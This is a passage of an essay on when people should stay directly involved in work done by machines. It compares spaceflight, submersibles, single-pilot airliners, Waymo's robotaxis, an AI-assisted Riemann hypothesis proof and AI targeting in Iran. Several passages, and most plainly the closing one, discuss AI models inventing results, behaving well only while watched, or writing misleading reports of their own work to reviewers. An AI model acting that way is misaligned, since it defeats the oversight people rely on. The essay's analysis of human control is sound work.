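People may be kept directly involved because they have skills that machines lack or because they are better at dealing with surprises. Both reasons depend on what machines can't do yet, but a timed trial can settle only questions about skill. It includes only the problems its organisers thought of, so it can't show how people or machines would deal with unexpected ones. Some surprises can also be handled from a distance, as when engineers on Earth repaired Voyager 1.

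Spaceflight is least useful as a guide to keeping control of AI. Controllers checked their spacecraft constantly for faults, but nobody feared that a rover would invent a measurement or behave well only while its operators were watching. Developers of AI models do fear such behavior. Anthropic said in November that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026).

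The collision at Mir comes closest to a lesson about control, because Vasily Tsibliyev was steering without the radar he needed. A person who makes the final decision with poor information has little real control.

### What carries over

As Mindell and colleagues pointed out, people on Earth control every robotic science mission, so the choice in space was between people at the site and people in an office. In field trials, geologists on site did better partly because the office had a poor connection. Anyone who wants a person directly involved in a job should therefore compare this with the best way of involving people remotely, because comparing it with a fully autonomous machine overstates the value of human presence.

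Most AI work has no physical site. The nearest equivalent to being on site is for a person to make or approve each decision as it comes up. The equivalent of working from the office is for a person to set the rules, check samples of the work and step in when something looks wrong.

An argument for keeping people involved that rests on machines' present limits also needs a review date, because it can become outdated. This happened to von Braun's argument that people were needed to change a telescope's film. Review matters most for projects that take a long time to build. In 2004 President Bush announced a return to the Moon, and the landing may come in 2028, when any comparison with the rovers of 2004 will be 24 years old. Tremper's July 2026 verdict on AI in space may still be right in 2028, but it should be checked before anyone relies on it.

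Anyone who pays for human presence because of its symbolic value should also say so, which NASA did not do when it flew John Glenn as a medical research subject. Dan Hart and Emily Sespico are more open in an essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where they accept that no robot can match the inspiration of seeing a person on the Moon. They put crewed flight at about thirty times the cost of robotic missions, but they give no breakdown, and the ratio could be much higher or lower depending on which missions one compares. They would save crews for the great moments and let robots do most of the exploring, building and upkeep. Once the purpose is clear, one can ask how many flights it needs. A majority of Americans thought Apollo worth its cost only in the month of the first landing, which suggests that the later landings added little symbolic value.

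A decision to keep people directly involved should account for everything it takes to protect and support them. In space, that means the cabin, the journey home, the delays after an accident, the limits a crew imposes on the machine, and rescues needed only because people are aboard, such as that of Starliner's crew.

These rules don't always favour machines. They largely support keeping people where they are in two older cases, one under the sea and one in the air.

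### Crewed submersibles

American scientists can explore the deep sea floor in person or remotely, and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts runs vehicles for both. The submersible Alvin takes three people down for the day, usually a pilot and two scientists. Jason carries nobody and is connected by cable to its ship, where pilots steer it from a control room and scientists watch its cameras with almost no delay. Because the remote team has a good connection, this is a fairer comparison of crewed and robotic exploration than any on Mars.

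A National Academies committee reviewed crewed submersibles in 2003. To inform the review, a government research programme asked scientists about their experience with the vehicles. NOAA's *NURP comments on NAS study* records that 32 of the 33 who replied strongly recommended keeping them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the request invited examples of how a crewed dive had helped.

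Some users thought Alvin much faster. *Optimizing Alvin's Use and NDSF Outreach* (2019), a set of slides from UNOLS, which coordinates American research ships, quotes one who collected as many samples in 6 hours with Alvin as in 24 with Jason. This is one user's account, and the slides were part of an effort to promote Alvin. According to WHOI's *Dive Statistics*, Alvin's dives last just under 7 hours on average, including the trip down and back, whereas Jason can stay down around the clock, so by this account each vehicle would bring up about the same number of samples per day at sea. The fourfold difference in speed is far smaller than the factor of 50 from the Utah trial, as one would expect if slow communication caused much of a rover's disadvantage.

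The remote vehicle also lets more people take part. In July 2026, a marine biologist on a cruise in the Labrador Sea was able to use both the crewed submersible Alvin and a remotely operated vehicle to explore the wrecks of two polar exploration ships, Quest and Terra Nova. In the National Deep Submergence Facility's *A tale of two vehicles*, the biologist calls seeing the sea floor in person "a powerful, even life-altering experience" and describes getting a sense of the wreck's size and shape. But nobody on the ship could see what the three people in Alvin saw. When the remote vehicle went down to Terra Nova, everyone aboard could watch, and a historian identified the helm while a biologist identified the sponges. The remote vehicle also scouted Quest for anything that might snag Alvin.

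The National Academies' *Future Needs in Deep Submergence Science* reported in 2004 that a day's operation cost about the same with the crewed submersible Alvin as with the remotely operated Jason. Both need a ship and a technical team of three to six, and the three people inside Alvin need air and warmth for only a few hours. Remotely operated vehicles were cheaper to build and spent longer on the bottom, while Alvin has to come up every day. Alvin also loses working time to faults. According to its users' reports for 2025, collected by UNOLS (2026), a battery problem sent one cruise back to port and a hydraulic problem stopped the diving for six days.

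Deep-sea dives are dangerous, but the risk has been manageable. Nobody has died in Alvin in more than sixty years. The privately built Titan, which no independent body had certified, imploded on a dive to the Titanic in 2023 and killed all five people aboard.

The National Academies committee advised using a combination of vehicles, with a second remotely operated vehicle, for about $5 million, and an improved crewed one. If money was short, it did not want a much deeper-diving submersible built at the expense of the remote vehicle. It also expected demand for crewed dives to stay high. The schedules in UNOLS (2026) and UNOLS's *Deep Submergence Scheduling* (2026) give a rough check on that forecast.

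| Vehicle | Days in 2025 | Days in 2026 | Days in 2027, funded by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvin (crewed) | 129 | 95 | 57 |
| Jason (steered through a cable) | 103 | 142 | 153 |
| Sentry (follows a programmed route without a cable) | 114 | 146 | 94 |

Alvin seems to be losing ground to Jason, though the 2027 figures are incomplete, and overhauls and ship movements also affect the schedule. Alvin still had more days than Jason as recently as 2025. These choices are some evidence of usefulness, because under the 2004 rules scientists didn't have to pay for either vehicle out of their National Science Foundation grants. After more than twenty years of competition from Jason, which has a good connection, some scientists still choose to go down. Their case rests partly on skill and partly on the experience itself, and since the price is similar, nobody has had to work out how much each matters.

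### Airliners with one pilot awake

Large airliners carry at least two pilots, and both normally stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed letting one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, so that long flights need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as current practice. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on two simulator experiments, a large survey, industry interviews and earlier literature. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety.

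Much of the trouble comes from how long it takes to get the second pilot back. People think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. A colleague asleep a few metres away can therefore take as long to help as a controller on Earth takes to answer a spacecraft near Mars. The trial procedure required woken pilots to wait 15 minutes before touching anything or joining in decisions, and most crews found this hard to follow, especially when the woken pilot was the captain.

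A second pilot also notices incapacitation and mistakes. In one simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to realise that a colleague was incapacitated. Rutten and his co-authors found no sensor that could detect this as reliably, particularly when someone was only partly impaired. During one experiment, a pilot flying alone picked the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was not corrected until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. The pilot on duty would also have to stay strapped in for two to two and a half hours, and healthy pilots need a toilet about every two hours.

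The second pilot thus guards against surprise and provides control, since each pilot checks the other. Sensors and ground staff are the obvious substitutes, but Rutten and colleagues couldn't judge how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work because the manufacturers had not supplied the details. Some of the experiments were also small. The study therefore showed that the change is unproven, not that it is dangerous. Because airline travel is already so safe, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who want fewer pilots.

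Supporting the extra pilot costs little here as well, because an airliner already has a pressurised cabin, food and toilets for its passengers. The passengers also share the cost of the pilot. The researchers expected no savings from the proposal unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts.

EASA set a condition but no review date. It will concentrate on better cockpit technology in aircraft that still carry two pilots, and any case for fewer will depend on how that technology performs there. This approach is worth copying because evidence for removing a person builds up while that person is still present. Its weakness is that, without a date, no one is obliged to check whether the industry has met the condition.

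### Driverless taxis

Of the jobs now passing to AI, driving is the closest to spaceflight, because a car, like a spacecraft, can travel with or without a person aboard. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles up to June and were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On this measure, skill is no longer a reason to keep a human driver.

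Yet on 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Six days earlier three of them had driven into a construction closure near San Francisco, and in a separate incident one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. The cars had made similar mistakes in May. Waymo then made corrections and gradually resumed its freeway service, but the cars kept entering closures. Roadworks are a routine part of driving, and an average crash rate didn't reveal that the cars lacked the skill to handle them.

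Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's record is hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be safer than people by "magnitudes" before they spread much further. That demand is about trust, but if the cars are also safer than people on freeways, which the overall crash figures can't show, every trip that goes back to a human driver adds some risk of injury.

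People support these cars remotely, as they do rovers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote helpers are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question to a helper and may accept or reject the advice. The signal takes about 0.15 seconds one way to reach helpers in the United States and 0.25 seconds to reach those abroad. Keeping 70 helpers on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, while the fleet covers about four million miles. Human drivers averaging 20 miles an hour would need 200,000 hours to cover that distance, so the helpers work about 6 percent as many hours as the drivers would.

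Nobody outside the industry knows how much this help matters. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene. Markey is a critic of the industry, but that doesn't change the fact that the companies refused. The intervention rate would show whether the cars achieved their record on their own or with their helpers.

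The arrangement has two weak points. Waymo's helpers don't watch the cars continuously, so they can't correct mistakes the software makes without flagging uncertainty. The helpers can also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on a remote helper's incorrect information. The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

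In November a state agency with the power to withdraw Waymo's permit stopped its cars, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel, much as EASA wants new cockpit technology proven with two pilots aboard. A driver in every taxi would have caught the mistakes sooner, but would also have brought back human driving errors and drivers' wages.

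### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. As recently as August, Anthropic had described a smaller result as a by-product of Claude's attempt on the hypothesis, which it "couldn't resolve". A claim made that summer that the hardest problems still needed human mathematicians would have been out of date within three months. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on the proof as the moment AI overtook them in perhaps the most difficult kind of mental work.

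People still took part in the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together. He credited Claude with a crucial late suggestion and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Other fields can learn the most from how mathematicians checked the proof. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can test every logical step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 working years to read the proof. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and announced the next day that every step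 was valid, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

So people kept control without reading the argument. They still have to read the short statement of the theorem, to make sure the computer has checked the right claim. Few other jobs allow this. Nobody can write down in a few lines of logic what counts as good driving or a lawful target, and without such a statement a computer has nothing exact to check against.

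Some mathematicians still feel that something is missing. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no readable paper with the code and later admitted that he had made the code far longer than necessary as a joke. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a British mathematician and prominent user of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it.

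That makes human understanding necessary by definition, just as Mindell's group made crews necessary by how they defined exploration. The theorem is proved whether or not anyone understands it. A better complaint is that people do mathematics partly to understand it, and a machine can't understand it for them. In a lecture before the proof appeared, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, drew the practical conclusion that his field should give less credit for being first and more for explaining, checking and simplifying results. That would openly reward the part that people value. Simplification had already started by 25 November, when a 76,000-line version appeared that computer checks also confirmed, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about five working weeks.

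### Targeting and the school in Minab

Human control matters far more when AI is used in war. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

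The system reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

The value of having a person make the final decision depends on what they know and how much time they have. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though each review could have taken much longer, since many officers probably worked in parallel and planners may have picked many of the targets long before. But if the intelligence was out of date, more time with the same file wouldn't have helped. The officer would have needed a recent picture of the building from a source other than the one that had proposed it as a target. Tsibliyev was in a similar position at Mir, where he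 had the controls but not the instrument he needed most.

Outdated information can cause targeting errors without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and the United States blamed outdated maps. Software could help by blocking any target that lacks recent imagery. But AI also increases the number of targets a staff can handle in a day, and therefore the number of outdated files that somebody has to catch.

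The reported warnings are more troubling. If they are confirmed, some people noticed a problem and others went ahead, so the failure lay in who had the power to stop a strike. Control also requires someone to answer for the result. While the findings remain secret, the public can't tell whether that should be the officer who approved the strike, the people who supplied the intelligence or the company that built the system.

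### The quarrel among AI leaders

In November 2026, AI companies disagreed publicly about whether humans should keep making decisions. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person, and that in many cases it should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

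Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The argument for letting machines make decisions is strong where people can measure the results. If a machine's decisions lead to fewer deaths, then requiring a human decision means more people die, and whoever insists on it should have to justify those deaths. A rule that always puts a person in charge, for example, would have kept drivers in all of Waymo's taxis.

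The argument for keeping people in charge holds even if AI makes better decisions. A society that gives up the power to overrule a decision-maker can't correct the mistake if the decision-maker turns out to be unreliable or to have different goals. Many people would add that governing themselves has value even when they do it badly. This is the same kind of reason as wanting to stand on Mars, and it would remain however much AI improved.

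Amodei's distinction between AI that performs tasks and AI that governs settles much of this. California could take the cars off its freeways because the cars couldn't influence that decision, whereas an AI that governed could influence its own removal. But many tasks together can have a large effect. Approving one target isn't governing, yet a system that helps strike a thousand targets in a day has a large influence on the course of a war. Whether a person can still reverse a decision is a better test than whether it counts as a task. By that test, a machine can choose a taxi's route with little worry, but it should not choose a target.

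### Where the comparison fails

Rovers improved so slowly that a committee could reasonably have reviewed the case for astronauts once a decade. Seventeen years passed between the landings of Opportunity and Perseverance on Mars. With AI, three months separated a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis from a proof, so an AI system has to be reviewed within months or with each new version. Fast change also undermines the evidence for relying on AI, because a good record may belong to software that is no longer in use, as Reimer noted about Waymo.

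The costs also differ. At $4.1 billion a launch, each of the four seats on an early Artemis flight costs about $1 billion, while an hour of an expert's attention costs perhaps a few hundred dollars. If money were the only consideration, keeping a person involved in AI work would nearly always be worth it. The larger drawback is delay. If a machine takes *t* hours to do a job and a person takes *r* hours to review it, the review makes the whole job 1 + *r*/*t* times as long, so the same review adds proportionally more time as the machine gets faster. An hour's review makes a ten-hour job a tenth longer, but it makes a six-minute job eleven times as long.

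Rover teams faced a mild form of this problem, since Perseverance often had to wait until the next morning for scientists to choose its targets. But NASA had no rival on Mars that could get ahead by skipping the scientists. A company or army that reviews everything may lose to one that doesn't, so careful review is unlikely to last without a rule that binds competitors too. People can also focus their attention by checking only samples of the work that can be undone, and reviewing all other work before it takes effect.

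Sampling assumes that the machine isn't hiding anything, and the spaceflight record doesn't show how to check that. Engineers could trust the memory readout from Voyager 1 because a broken chip can't deliberately deceive anyone. An AI model writes reports on its own work, so a reviewer who reads only those reports is relying on the model to be honest. The reviewer needs evidence that the model didn't write and can't change, such as a computer's log of the commands it ran or a fresh photograph of the target.
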